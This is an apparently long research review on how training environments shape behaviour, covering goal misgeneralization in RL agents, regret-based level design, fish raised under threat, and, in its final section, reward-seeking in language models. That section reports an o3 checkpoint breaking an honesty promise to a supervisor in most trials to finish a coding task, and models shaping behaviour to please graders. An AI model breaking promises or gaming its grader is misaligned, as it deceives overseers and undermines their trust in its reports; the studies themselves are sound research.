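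Such an experiment would also have to remove the pursuers after training, which matters more if agents can settle into different roles. In Reddi and Vinnicombe's grid, the agent that goes straight would already have the best policy if the other agent disappeared. The agent that learned to wait might lose time on every crossing, even though both trained in the same environment.

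## Experiments that widen or narrow the training environments

Researchers can study how training environments shape behaviour by changing the set of environments and then testing the trained agents somewhere new. Early experiments tested whether agents would avoid familiar dangers in unfamiliar layouts. Later experiments tested whether agents would still pursue the intended goal, which is closer to the problem of an agent that hides after its pursuer has gone.

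### Familiar dangers in new layouts

Kenton and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of their lava grids. Even after training on 1,000 grids, agents that performed perfectly on those grids sometimes walked into the lava in new ones. Other researchers had earlier found that 10,000 layouts could be enough for perfect generalisation in similar grids.

Averaging the value estimates of nine separately trained networks reduced these accidents. So did adding a "blocker", a separate network that learned to predict which moves lead into lava and vetoed them. With more than 100 training grids, however, agents with a blocker reached the goal in fewer new grids than agents without one. Kenton and colleagues suggest this happened because the blocker also vetoed safe moves.

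They also trained agents on 10 to 200 levels of a simplified version of CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps from left to right to reach a coin. Lava was the only hazard. Averaging several agents hardly helped here, perhaps because a fall becomes unavoidable several steps before the agent lands. Agents lost 5 points whether they fell into the lava or ran out of time, so they had less reason than the researchers to prefer a timeout.

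In both games, narrow training made agents too bold in new layouts. But those layouts came from the same generator as the training ones, so the experiment doesn't show what these agents would do once the danger was gone.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used a fuller version of CoinRun with enemies and other obstacles. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned a reward. The game generated a wide variety of training levels, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach.

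The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which an agent gets stuck or dies. Under their formal definition, the agent earns little reward in the new environment, but its behaviour fits pursuing some goal better than following an unoptimised routine. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, for instance after a little extra training. Neither definition requires the agent to represent a goal internally.

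Suppose an agent enters an empty arena with a new layout, finds its way to the shelter and stays there. If a little extra training would get it to walk to the goal instead, its hiding counts as goal misgeneralization. If an agent stands in a corner because it can't find its way, that does not count.

The training levels varied in many ways, but none of the variation separated "reach the coin" from "go right". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) likewise includes a general lemma that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralization.

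When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, agents missed it much less often, and more randomisation helped further. Moving the coin changes little else about a level, whereas removing the walls in hide-and-seek took away the hiders' cover.

Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every training level, but only within the last fifth of the level. Their agents then collected coins anywhere in the level, so training did not have to cover every position used in the test. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent needed more variety. It was trained to find cheese in or near the upper right corner, and it kept relying on that location unless the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

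### What the agent had learned

Both research groups made the coin invisible to test whether it affected the agents' behavior. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with a fixed coin scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not, which suggests that they collected coins only by bumping into them. Langosco and colleagues found that such agents missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, so the coin may have had some effect.

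Langosco and colleagues then examined the two parts of their agent, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than earlier, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference.

The critic seemed to assign a high value to the end wall, so the researchers made that wall permeable. The actor passed through all 114 times it reached the wall and kept moving right, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. An actor that had been heading for the wall should have stopped there. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to assign a high value to the end of the level, though the reward came only from the coin. A hiding agent's estimate of danger might likewise be a poor guide to what it will do.

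Another of their experiments is closer to hiding because it involved objects that were useful only as a means to a reward. Agents collected keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Using a shelter could become a similar habit if it always helped in training.

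Researchers can sometimes read such a rule directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a method that produces policies as decision trees, which people can inspect. In its case study, the agent reliably solved a grid where the goal and the lava never moved, but it had not learned the general task of reaching the goal.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

Shah and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to removing the pursuer. Their agent moved around a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chased it. An apple earned 1 point, and meeting a monster without a shield cost 1 point. If the agent had a shield, the encounter destroyed both the shield and the monster. Shields earned no points, so they were worth collecting only while monsters remained.

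The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested all of them for 200 steps. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so agents trained on the shortest episodes had little experience without them. In the longer test, these agents often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields only about as often as an agent that moved at random.

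The agents therefore kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, even though they could see the whole grid. This defensive habit persisted only in part, since the agents trained on short episodes still collected some apples. Collecting shields also differs from hiding, though both keep the agent from earning reward elsewhere.

Longer training episodes gave the agents more safe experience, but also more practice at carrying several shields, which may have helped them learn when to stop collecting them. A cleaner test would keep the episode length fixed and vary only how often the monsters were absent.

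### Why training neglects rare situations

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few revealing situations may not be enough to teach an agent the intended goal. For example, a mouse might earn 1 point for finding cheese in a maze. In most mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" works as well as "go to the cheese". Only mazes with the cheese elsewhere distinguish the two goals.

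Suppose the intended goal and its stand-in, going to the corner, call for different behavior in one training maze out of a thousand. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.001 points per maze on average. Real training stops at a policy whose average score is within some small ε of the highest possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the share of such mazes is no larger than ε, at least one policy within that margin pursues the stand-in everywhere. The theorem shows that this failure is possible, not that it will happen.

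Their remedy uses regret, which they define for each level as:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is a level, V is the average discounted reward, and the maximum is over all policies π′. For the corner-seeking mouse, regret is zero when the cheese is in the corner and close to 1 when it is nearby but not in the corner. A designer that chooses levels to maximise regret will therefore keep supplying mazes with the cheese outside the corner until the mouse learns to find it.

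The mouse learns to minimize its largest regret, an objective called minimax regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best on this measure also earns within ε of the highest possible average reward on any mix of the available levels it later meets.

### Regret against ordinary randomisation

The researchers tested the idea in three kinds of maze. Ordinary randomisation drew levels from a fixed mix. They varied the share of levels that separated the two goals, then tested the agents on that kind of level.

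| Environment | Rewarded goal | Stand-in | Share of separating levels that randomisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The regret-based methods stored levels with high estimated regret and trained the agent on them repeatedly. PLR selected only from levels made by the random generator, while ACCEL also made edited copies of stored levels. When the cheese was usually in the corner and 1 per cent of levels separated the goals, all the regret-based methods succeeded and randomisation failed.

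ACCEL did best when the researchers calculated the highest possible reward for each level exactly. It then coped with every share they tried above zero, down to 0.001 per cent, in all three environments. Designers can rarely calculate the highest possible reward for a realistic task, so the researchers also estimated it from the highest reward any attempt had achieved on that level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than randomisation in the keys-and-chests mazes. Agents seldom earned a high reward by chance where chests were scarce, so the estimate missed much of their regret.

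No method could select separating levels if the generator never produced any. In that case, ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. Similarly, to teach the agent about safety, the arena's designer has to be able to remove the pursuer as well as choose among hostile layouts.

Longer training only partly compensated. In the dish mazes, randomisation gradually began to work at a share of 0.1 per cent after more than 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods had after 200 million.

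The format of the agent's input also mattered. It marked the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When the researchers marked the dish only once, even randomisation became fairly reliable at small shares. The share an agent needs therefore depends partly on how its input represents the environment, and a conspicuous shelter might require more safe arenas than an inconspicuous one.

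### Hard levels and hopeless levels

A designer could instead choose the levels that give the agent the lowest reward. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed why this fails. The easiest way to stop an agent from reaching a goal is to wall the goal in. Every policy then gets the same reward, so the agent cannot learn which actions are better.

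Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured this problem in the mazes where the cheese was usually in the corner. When they chose levels by low reward instead of regret, in most runs about 80 per cent of the stored levels were impossible, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary random levels. Agents trained this way did badly even in mazes with the cheese in its usual place.

A designer rewarded for regret gains nothing by choosing a level that no policy can solve. If the best possible policy and the agent both earn zero there, the regret is zero.

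Dennis and colleagues approximated the best policy by training a second agent. In their method, PAIRED, both agents attempt each maze, and the designer's reward is the second agent's score minus the first's, so the designer is rewarded for mazes that only the second agent can solve. If faster solutions score higher, the reward is largest for the easiest of these mazes, because the second agent solves them fastest. As the first agent improves, the designer has to find harder mazes.

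PAIRED agents solved 40 per cent of trials in a hand-built labyrinth, compared with 10 per cent for agents trained on mazes designed to minimise their reward and none for agents trained on random mazes. In a harder maze, the PAIRED agents solved 18 per cent and the others none. Each figure comes from only 50 trials, with five training runs per method.

The earlier peeking example, in which the agent gives up 0.1 reward to find out whether the arena is safe, shows how these objectives would affect hiding. Suppose 1 per cent of arenas are safe.

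| Policy | Reward if safe | Reward if hostile | Average reward | Lowest reward | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave | 1 | −1 | −0.98 | −1 | 1 |
| Peek first | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.09 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Staying gives the best average reward and the best worst-case result. Only the regret objective favours peeking. An agent that always stays has a regret of 1 in every safe arena, so a regret-maximising designer would keep presenting safe arenas until the agent started to peek.

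If 99 per cent of later arenas are hostile, however, the peeking agent earns less on average than one that never looks. The guarantee that Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove is also weaker here, because it assumes that the agent can see the whole level. When it can't, some regret may be unavoidable, such as the 0.1 for peeking in this example.

### Two goals in sequence

These experiments kept one rewarded goal throughout training. An engineer might instead train an agent first in hostile arenas, then in safe ones. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how an earlier stage of training affects behaviour after a later stage.

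The researchers trained agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. Some agents had one goal throughout, such as a red cross. Others trained for three million steps on one goal and then three million on another. They then placed pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. The full study covered 298 agents and 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes for each pair.

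The agents' choices in these unfamiliar situations were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent. In about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did.

Agents often kept their preferences from the first stage after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red strongly but crosses only weakly.

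Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum reaches a target. In a simplified version, all features start at 0, the target is 1, and training divides any increase equally between the goal's colour and shape.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
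| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After an agent trains on a red diamond, it already gives a red cross a value of 0.5 because the cross is red. Only another 0.5 is needed, so the cross shape gains just 0.25. If the agent trains on the red cross first, it values crosses more than diamonds. With a blue diamond and a red cross, the order makes no difference because the goals share neither color nor shape.

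The full model lets some features gain value faster than others, and lets training on one feature change the value of another. When the agent had a clear preference, the model predicted it correctly in about 88 per cent of cases. A version that ignored the first stage of training was correct in 77 per cent, and one that included both stages but ignored their order was correct in 87 per cent. The first stage therefore mattered a good deal, but the order of the stages usually mattered much less.

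The mazes contained no danger, and each agent came from a single training run, so the results apply only tentatively to hiding. The agent could also keep valuing the first goal's features because the second stage often gave it no reason to stop. In a safe arena, though, hiding reduces the agent's reward, so further training there should weaken the habit if the agent explores enough. The agent might still hide in situations that the safe stage never included, such as an arena with a harmless moving cart.

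### A proposed experiment on the share of safe arenas

None of these studies varied how often the pursuer was absent and then measured hiding in safe arenas. The experiment proposed below would do both, but its predictions are untested.

Every episode would use a new layout, with the agent starting in a shelter. Leaving and staying would earn the same average rewards as in the peeking example. Instead of peeking, the agent could listen for birdsong from the shelter, with no penalty except a small delay. The frequency of birdsong in each type of arena would match the earlier birdsong example. When peeking reduces its reward, an agent that hides when only 1 per cent of arenas are safe might have found the best policy, as in the table above. If it can listen for birdsong instead, the best policy is to come out once it has heard enough.

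Four groups of agents would train with 0, 1, 10 and 50 per cent safe arenas, with at least 30 runs in each group. Every agent would train on 10 million hostile episodes, plus about 101,000 safe episodes in the 1 per cent group, 1.1 million in the 10 per cent group and 10 million in the 50 per cent group. A fifth group would train on 20 million hostile episodes to test whether longer training alone made a difference.

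The researchers would then freeze the policies and test them in 1,000 new safe arenas. They would measure hiding as how much more time an agent spent in the shelter than agents that had never trained with a pursuer. They would also need to test the agents in hostile arenas, because an agent that always left the shelter would look successful in the safe ones.

| Theory | 0% safe | 1% safe | 10% safe | 50% safe |
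|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns to apply Bayes' rule | Stays | Leaves after at least 4 songs | Leaves after at least 2 songs | Leaves after at least 1 song |
| Training neglects rare situations | Stays | Probably stays | Could go either way | Leaves |
| Early captures end exploration | Stays | Stays in about 95% of runs | Stays in about 59% of runs | Stays in about 3% of runs |
| Training minimises regret over sampled arenas | Stays | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
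| Training minimises regret and can remove the pursuer | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |

As in the earlier birdsong example, the song counts are minimums that assume no silent steps, and a real network might not follow Bayes' rule at 0 per cent.

The prediction about rare situations follows from how little the agent would lose by ignoring the birdsong. The average loss is at most 0.01 per episode when 1 per cent of arenas are safe, 0.1 at 10 per cent and 0.5 at 50 per cent. Judging by the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied, the change could come somewhere between 1 and 10 per cent, but the threshold might differ in an arena.

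The percentages for early captures are based on an agent that gives up for good if its first five ventures all take place in hostile arenas, but real agents would usually explore more. The early-capture theory predicts large differences between runs with the same share of safe arenas, whereas neglect of rare situations should affect most runs in a group similarly.

The risk allocation hypothesis predicts no difference between the groups, because each episode starts afresh and the agent carries no hunger from one to the next. Testing that hypothesis would require giving the agent an energy supply that carried over between arenas.

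Another comparison could test whether the order of training matters. Three versions of the 10 per cent group would meet their safe arenas at the beginning, at the end or throughout training. If order matters as little as it usually did for Brown and Young, all three should behave similarly. But hiding and leaving conflict directly, unlike most of the goals Brown and Young used, so the last stage of training might have a larger effect.

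If the agents in the 1 per cent group stayed hidden, the researchers could repeat their training and make them leave the shelter in a random tenth of episodes. If the agents had hidden because they stopped exploring too early, they should now discover the safe arenas and learn to use the birdsong. If they still hid, it would be more likely that safe arenas were too rare to influence training, and the researchers could next present those arenas more often.

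## Animals raised under high and low threat

In experiments on animals, researchers take the danger away and test what remains, a step missing from the experiments on trained hiders. They give one group frequent signs of danger and another group none, then present both with something new. Most of this work uses fish, and the sign of danger is a smell. When a predator bites a fish, the damaged skin releases chemicals called alarm cues, which other fish of the same species react to without having to learn to. Researchers can therefore make a tank seem dangerous without putting a predator in it.

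### Fear of anything new

In 2013 Grant Brown and colleagues exposed young convict cichlids and wood frog tadpoles to alarm cues several times a day for four days. The cues indicated that something was attacking, but not what it was. Afterwards the animals reacted with fear to any unfamiliar smell, while animals kept in safe conditions did not. Biologists call this fear of novelty neophobia.

Ferrari, McCormick and colleagues (2015), in *Living in a risky world*, gave a similar treatment to whitetail damselfish. They caught the young fish off the Great Barrier Reef as they were moving from the open sea to the reef, when predators eat more than 60 per cent of them within a day or two. Half the fish received alarm cues three times a day for four days, and the other half plain seawater. Each fish then spent a day alone in a tank with a piece of dead coral for shelter. The researchers counted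 its bites at food and its movements across a grid for four minutes. They then added the smell of an unfamiliar predator and counted again.

After the smell arrived, the high-risk fish cut their feeding and movement by about half, while the low-risk fish reacted to it no more than to seawater. The two groups had fed and moved about equally before the smell arrived, so four days of danger had not taught the high-risk fish to hide all the time. Their behaviour fitted a narrower rule of hiding from anything unfamiliar.

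The high-risk fish also reacted about 60 per cent faster to a test tube dropped into the water, and they survived better with real predators. The researchers put groups of four fish in outdoor pools for 22 hours with either a lizardfish, which ambushes its prey, or a moonwrasse, which chases it. The reported statistics imply that the high-risk fish had a large advantage against lizardfish (about 2.2 standard deviations) and a moderate one against moonwrasse (about 0.65), though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the second comes from paired trials. Ferrari and colleagues could not tell which of the changes in the fish improved their survival.

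Newly caught fish, tested before the treatment, already feared the smells of a predator, a harmless plant-eater and almond extract. The low-risk fish no longer feared an unfamiliar predator's smell when they were tested about six days after capture. The alarm cues may therefore have preserved a fear the fish already had, and part of the survival gap may reflect the low-risk fish losing that fear in a safe tank. But the cues could also restore the fear. Fish that first spent ten quiet days in the laboratory stopped reacting to new smells, then reacted again after four days of alarm cues.

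In *Background level of risk and the survival of predator-naive prey*, Ferrari, McCormick and colleagues (2015) released young fish into the wild. Those from high-risk conditions survived better, and so did those that had learned to recognise a predator. The two benefits seemed to be additive. *Embryonic background risk promotes the survival of tadpoles facing surface predators* reports a similar advantage for tadpoles that encountered signs of danger before they hatched.

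Meuthen, Baldauf and colleagues (2016), in *Predator-induced neophobia in juvenile cichlids*, argued that earlier studies could not distinguish a general fear of novelty from a fear limited to one sense. Brown, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *Risk-induced neophobia*, found the general fear in cichlids. Fish that had learned of danger by smell or by sight became wary of both new smells and new sights.

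The effect also appears in animals with no recent history of danger. In *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish*, Thapa, Salahinejad and colleagues (2024) used year-old fish from a line that laboratories had bred for generations. After 15 exposures over five days, the high-risk fish swam less in an unfamiliar tank, stayed nearer the bottom and took longer to approach the surface. In a second experiment, the two groups behaved alike after half an hour to get used to the new tank, but the smell of trout frightened only the high-risk fish.

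The zebrafish study also has a sounder analysis. Fish that share a tank influence each other, so Thapa and colleagues treated each tank as one unit. The damselfish received alarm cues in groups of ten, but the analysis counted every fish as independent, which can make a difference look more certain than it is. Maud Ferrari or Grant Brown was involved in nearly all of these studies, so replications by unconnected laboratories would strengthen the evidence more than tests on another species would.

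### How long the caution lasts

Fear can last for weeks after the danger ends or disappear within days. In *The propensity for re-triggered predation fear in a prey fish*, Crane, Feyten and colleagues (2020) tested whether the number of exposures to alarm cues matters as well as the total amount of cue. They caught adult guppies in a stretch of river in Trinidad that had no predators of adults. One group received nine exposures, another received one, and a third received a single exposure nine times as strong.

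One ordinary exposure had no detectable effect. Nine ordinary exposures and the single strong exposure both made fish fear a new smell the next day, and the strong exposure also made them more fearful before any smell arrived. After eight days, only the fish with nine exposures still feared a new smell. Both groups had received the same total amount of alarm cue, so spreading it over repeated events made the fear last longer. Crane and colleagues suggest that repeated attacks lead a fish to expect more of them, while a single attack may have been an isolated incident.

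Age also affects how long fear lasts. Joyce, Demers and colleagues (2016), in *Risk-induced neophobia is constrained by ontogeny in juvenile convict cichlids*, exposed cichlids to risk at different stages of life and found that fear lasted longest in the youngest fish.

| Animals | Time since the danger stopped | Fear of novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Damselfish exposed soon after capture | 15 days | Present, with no sign of fading |
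| Damselfish exposed after ten safe days | 8 days | Not detected |
| Guppies, nine ordinary exposures | 8 days | Present |
| Guppies, one strong exposure | 8 days | Not detected |
| Cichlids exposed as eggs or hatchlings | 21 days | Present |
| Cichlids exposed as juveniles | 21 days | Not detected, though present after one day |

The two groups of damselfish received identical treatment, but the fear lasted at least twice as long in the first group. Ferrari and colleagues think that ten days of safety at a critical stage made the second group less responsive to later danger. The second group was also older, so age could also explain the difference. Joyce and colleagues found no induced fear in adult cichlids, but adult guppies and zebrafish did acquire it, so it is not generally limited to young fish.

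Fear of novelty could return even after it seemed to have gone. Crane and colleagues gave some of the guppies one more ordinary exposure a day before the final test. This brought the fear back to about its original strength in fish that had earlier had the strong exposure, but had no detectable effect on fish that had earlier had only one ordinary exposure.

### Do animals under constant danger hide less?

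These results seem to conflict with the risk allocation hypothesis, which predicts weaker defences during each threat when threats are common. Tests of that hypothesis usually measure the response to a danger the animal already recognises. Fernández-Juricic and Rodriguez-Prieto describe several studies in which animals with a history of frequent danger used refuges less or reduced their activity less, and they report consistent support for the hypothesis in cichlids. In *Foraging under uniform risk from different types of predators*, voles fed more just after a riskier period ended, as if making up for missed meals, and took about a day to adjust to the new level of danger.

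Across species the record is mixed. Ferrari and colleagues found this in their 2009 review, and Meuthen still called the results inconsistent in 2025. Meuthen goes through eight earlier tests on snails and adds a ninth:

| Snail | Finding | Support for the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| *Littorina* | Fed more in danger as danger lasted longer, but no more in safety | Partial |
| *Nucella lapillus*, one test | No sign of the predicted pattern | None |
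| *Nucella lapillus*, another test | Part of the pattern, and only in starved snails | Partial |
| *Nucella lapillus*, exposed as embryos | More defensive in safety, unchanged in danger | None |
| *Physa gyrina* | Fitted the prediction | Yes |
| *Physa pomilia* | Weaker response to repeated danger, but only in the offspring of wild-caught snails | Mixed |
| *Physa acuta*, one test | Less defensive in both safety and danger | Yes |
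| *Physa acuta*, another test | Less defensive in danger, unchanged in safety | Partial |
| *Physa acuta*, Meuthen's test | Weaker response to alarm cues and to plain water | Partial |

Two of the nine tests support the hypothesis, two do not, and five give partial or mixed results. Several of the partial results confirm that snails defend themselves less when danger is frequent, but not that they feed more when they are safe.

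For the ninth test, Meuthen raised snails for their first 28 days after hatching in water that either contained alarm cues about six days a week or never contained them. He then counted how many of the 373 survivors crawled out of the water, which keeps them safe from aquatic predators. Fresh alarm cues made more snails crawl out in both groups, but the snails raised with alarm cues responded less. They also responded less when he added only water, perhaps because the snails felt the disturbance and treated it as a possible threat.

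A weaker response may mean only that an animal has got used to the smell, not that it is weighing food against danger. The starved *Nucella* are more informative, because an animal that had just got used to the smell would have no obvious reason to ignore it only when hungry. The best tests of the theory vary both hunger and danger, but few experiments do this.

Some animals can learn how danger varies over time, as the hypothesis assumes. In *Learning Temporal Patterns of Risk in a Predator-Diverse Environment*, young damselfish learned what time of day danger usually came, and a predator's smell significantly reduced their feeding only at that time. Alarm cues reduced feeding equally at any time. Fear of novelty may be more useful when danger follows no pattern, and *Unpredictable risk enhances induced neophobia in northern red-bellied dace* (Demers, Chivers and colleagues, 2020) found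 that unpredictable danger strengthened this fear.

### How both results can hold

The small two-action model can produce both patterns. Suppose the agent, just once, meets an unfamiliar smell instead of clearly seeing the danger as it usually does, and such smells are twice as likely in dangerous steps as in safe ones. Hiding is still better when the expected loss from venturing out exceeds the reward of 1. That loss is now the chance that the step is dangerous times 0.45 times the value of the agent's future.

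| Share of dangerous steps | Chance that the smell means danger | Expected loss after the smell | Expected loss after a clear sign of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.74 | 4.05 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.84 | 0.89 |

After a clear sign of danger, the expected loss falls steadily as danger becomes more common, which is the risk allocation pattern. After an unfamiliar smell, the loss first rises, because the smell is more likely to mean danger, and then falls, because the agent has less of a future to protect. The agent should therefore hide from the smell when danger is common, but ignore it when danger is rare or almost constant.

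The damselfish probably belong between the first two rows. They met alarm cues three times a day, in tanks with a water flow of about one tankful an hour, and had as much food as they wanted. In risk allocation terms, their "high-risk" life consisted of short alarms separated by long safe periods. Meuthen's snails, which lived among alarm cues almost continuously, were closer to the last row.

### Inherited and learned caution

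No predator attacked the damselfish during their four days of treatment. The alarm cues worked because the fish had inherited a response to them, much as Kanagawa and Doya's simulated prey inherited a reward that made predators unpleasant. A newly initialised network has no such response, and would learn to respond to an alarm signal only after captures had followed it often enough. This helps explain why 12 exposures changed the damselfish, while Chen and colleagues' simulated hiders trained for eight million steps. For an agent to learn caution as quickly, an engineer would have to build in the signal's meaning or teach it beforehand.

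It is often hard to tell how much of an animal's caution is inherited. The guppies came from a place where fish do not normally fear new smells, so they seem to have inherited a readiness to become fearful rather than the fear itself. The newly caught damselfish may have inherited their fear of novelty, or acquired it in the open sea or in the trap. The different responses of *Physa pomilia* from wild and laboratory parents may be genetic, but parents can also pass on effects of their own experience. *A neuro-behavioural model of neophobia* (2026) suggests that species with a long history in dangerous habitats may have more innate fears or generalise more readily from learned fears, and calls for experiments to distinguish these possibilities.

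The figures for how long fear lasts in animals do not apply to a frozen policy. The damselfish that lost their fear within a week were still learning, forgetting or growing up. An agent cannot do any of these if it resets its memory at the start of each episode and no longer updates its network.

Being able to learn doesn't guarantee recovery either. In *Uncertainty in risky environments*, minnows could watch other minnows that had learned whether a smell was safe or dangerous. Minnows from a high-risk background moved and fed less than others, and their fearful state interfered with what they learned from their companions. In the hot stove effect, a learner stays wrong because it no longer tries the option it fears, but the minnows' problem went further, since they made poor use of evidence they already had.

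The designs of these experiments transfer to reinforcement learning more easily than their results. Researchers could test an agent trained among pursuers in an empty arena, with a familiar pursuer, and with an unfamiliar but harmless object. The unfamiliar object matters because the damselfish would have looked unaffected in a test without a new smell. Researchers could also vary how many times an agent is captured while keeping the total penalty the same, as with the guppies. If an agent kept learning in safe arenas until it stopped hiding, they could then have it captured once more to see whether the habit was gone or could easily return.

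## Language models trained on skewed sets of tasks

A language model has abilities before reinforcement learning begins, much as the damselfish have an inherited response to alarm cues. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of writing. After this stage, called pretraining, the model can imitate careful programmers, cheats, nervous officials and many others.

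Reinforcement learning then changes how often the model does each of these things. Developers give the model a task, such as fixing a program, and sample several attempts. A grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a set of software tests, a comparison with a known answer, or another language model with a list of criteria. The algorithm makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The model is the policy, each attempt is an episode, and the task with its tools and grader is the environment.

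A new agent in the arena would have to discover hiding through random moves, but a pretrained model has already read about hiding, fighting and cheating. Training can reward only the strategies that the model tries, so it matters how often the model tries each one. If the algorithm compares eight attempts at a task in each batch, a strategy the model uses in one attempt out of ten will appear in 57 per cent of batches, while one it uses once in a thousand attempts will appear in fewer than 1 per cent.

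Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* focuses on a model's state before reinforcement learning and describes a "rich-get-richer" process. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that early in reinforcement learning, models overwhelmingly sample tokens they have already explored rather than the best ones. It also warns that the variety of a model's outputs can collapse, which can make further training useless or even harmful. Further training can likewise fail to help an agent that has stopped leaving its shelter, because the agent no longer tries anything else.

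### Pleasing the grader

Nearly every task in this kind of training has a grader, so a model can earn the same reward by doing what its developers intended or by working out what the grader will accept. The coin at the end of the CoinRun level created the same ambiguity. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second strategy reward-seeking and measure it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

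Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a simulated boat that earned a high reward by spinning around. The boat was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a reward to seek. A language model would be reward-seeking without reward hacking if it noticed that it could cheat on a software test, inferred that a grader would probably catch the cheating, and so solved the problem properly.

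To tell the two strategies apart, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished at any cost. The researchers used training instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test. In one of their examples, a model decided to favour the users because it thought the test's graders would reward this.

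They applied this method to checkpoints, or saved versions, from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents on which the grader rewards finishing | Documents on which the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
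|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it trained on any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It became honest when it learned from them that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described the company's leadership as preferring task completion. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents drew attention to honesty whichever preferences they described.

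Højmark and colleagues have some evidence that later checkpoints do not simply learn more from documents. In 14 coding evaluations, the documents concerned harmless style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks. When the grader disagreed with someone else, later checkpoints tended to side with the grader more strongly. When two other parties disagreed, such as users and developers, the effect of the documents stayed flat or changed comparatively little. A general improvement in learning from documents should have increased the effect in both cases.

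The size of the trend varied between evaluations. All the checkpoints came from one run, during which many things changed, including the model's general ability, so comparing them can't show which part of the training caused the increase. Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b. On average, the documents shifted behaviour towards the grader by 33 percentage points in the original model and by 86 points in versions that others had trained to reward hack.

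*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the increase in grader-following. This was a course project, and Olmo 3 was trained differently from o3, so it doesn't refute the finding about o3. But it suggests that reinforcement learning with graders doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

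### Why more variety may not help

Moving the coin stopped many agents from running past it because the move separated the two goals. Højmark and colleagues doubt that training on a wider range of tasks would work as well against reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences earns a high reward on every new task, so training doesn't penalise it for seeking reward. Choosing tasks by regret has the same weakness if the designer calculates regret from the grader's scores.

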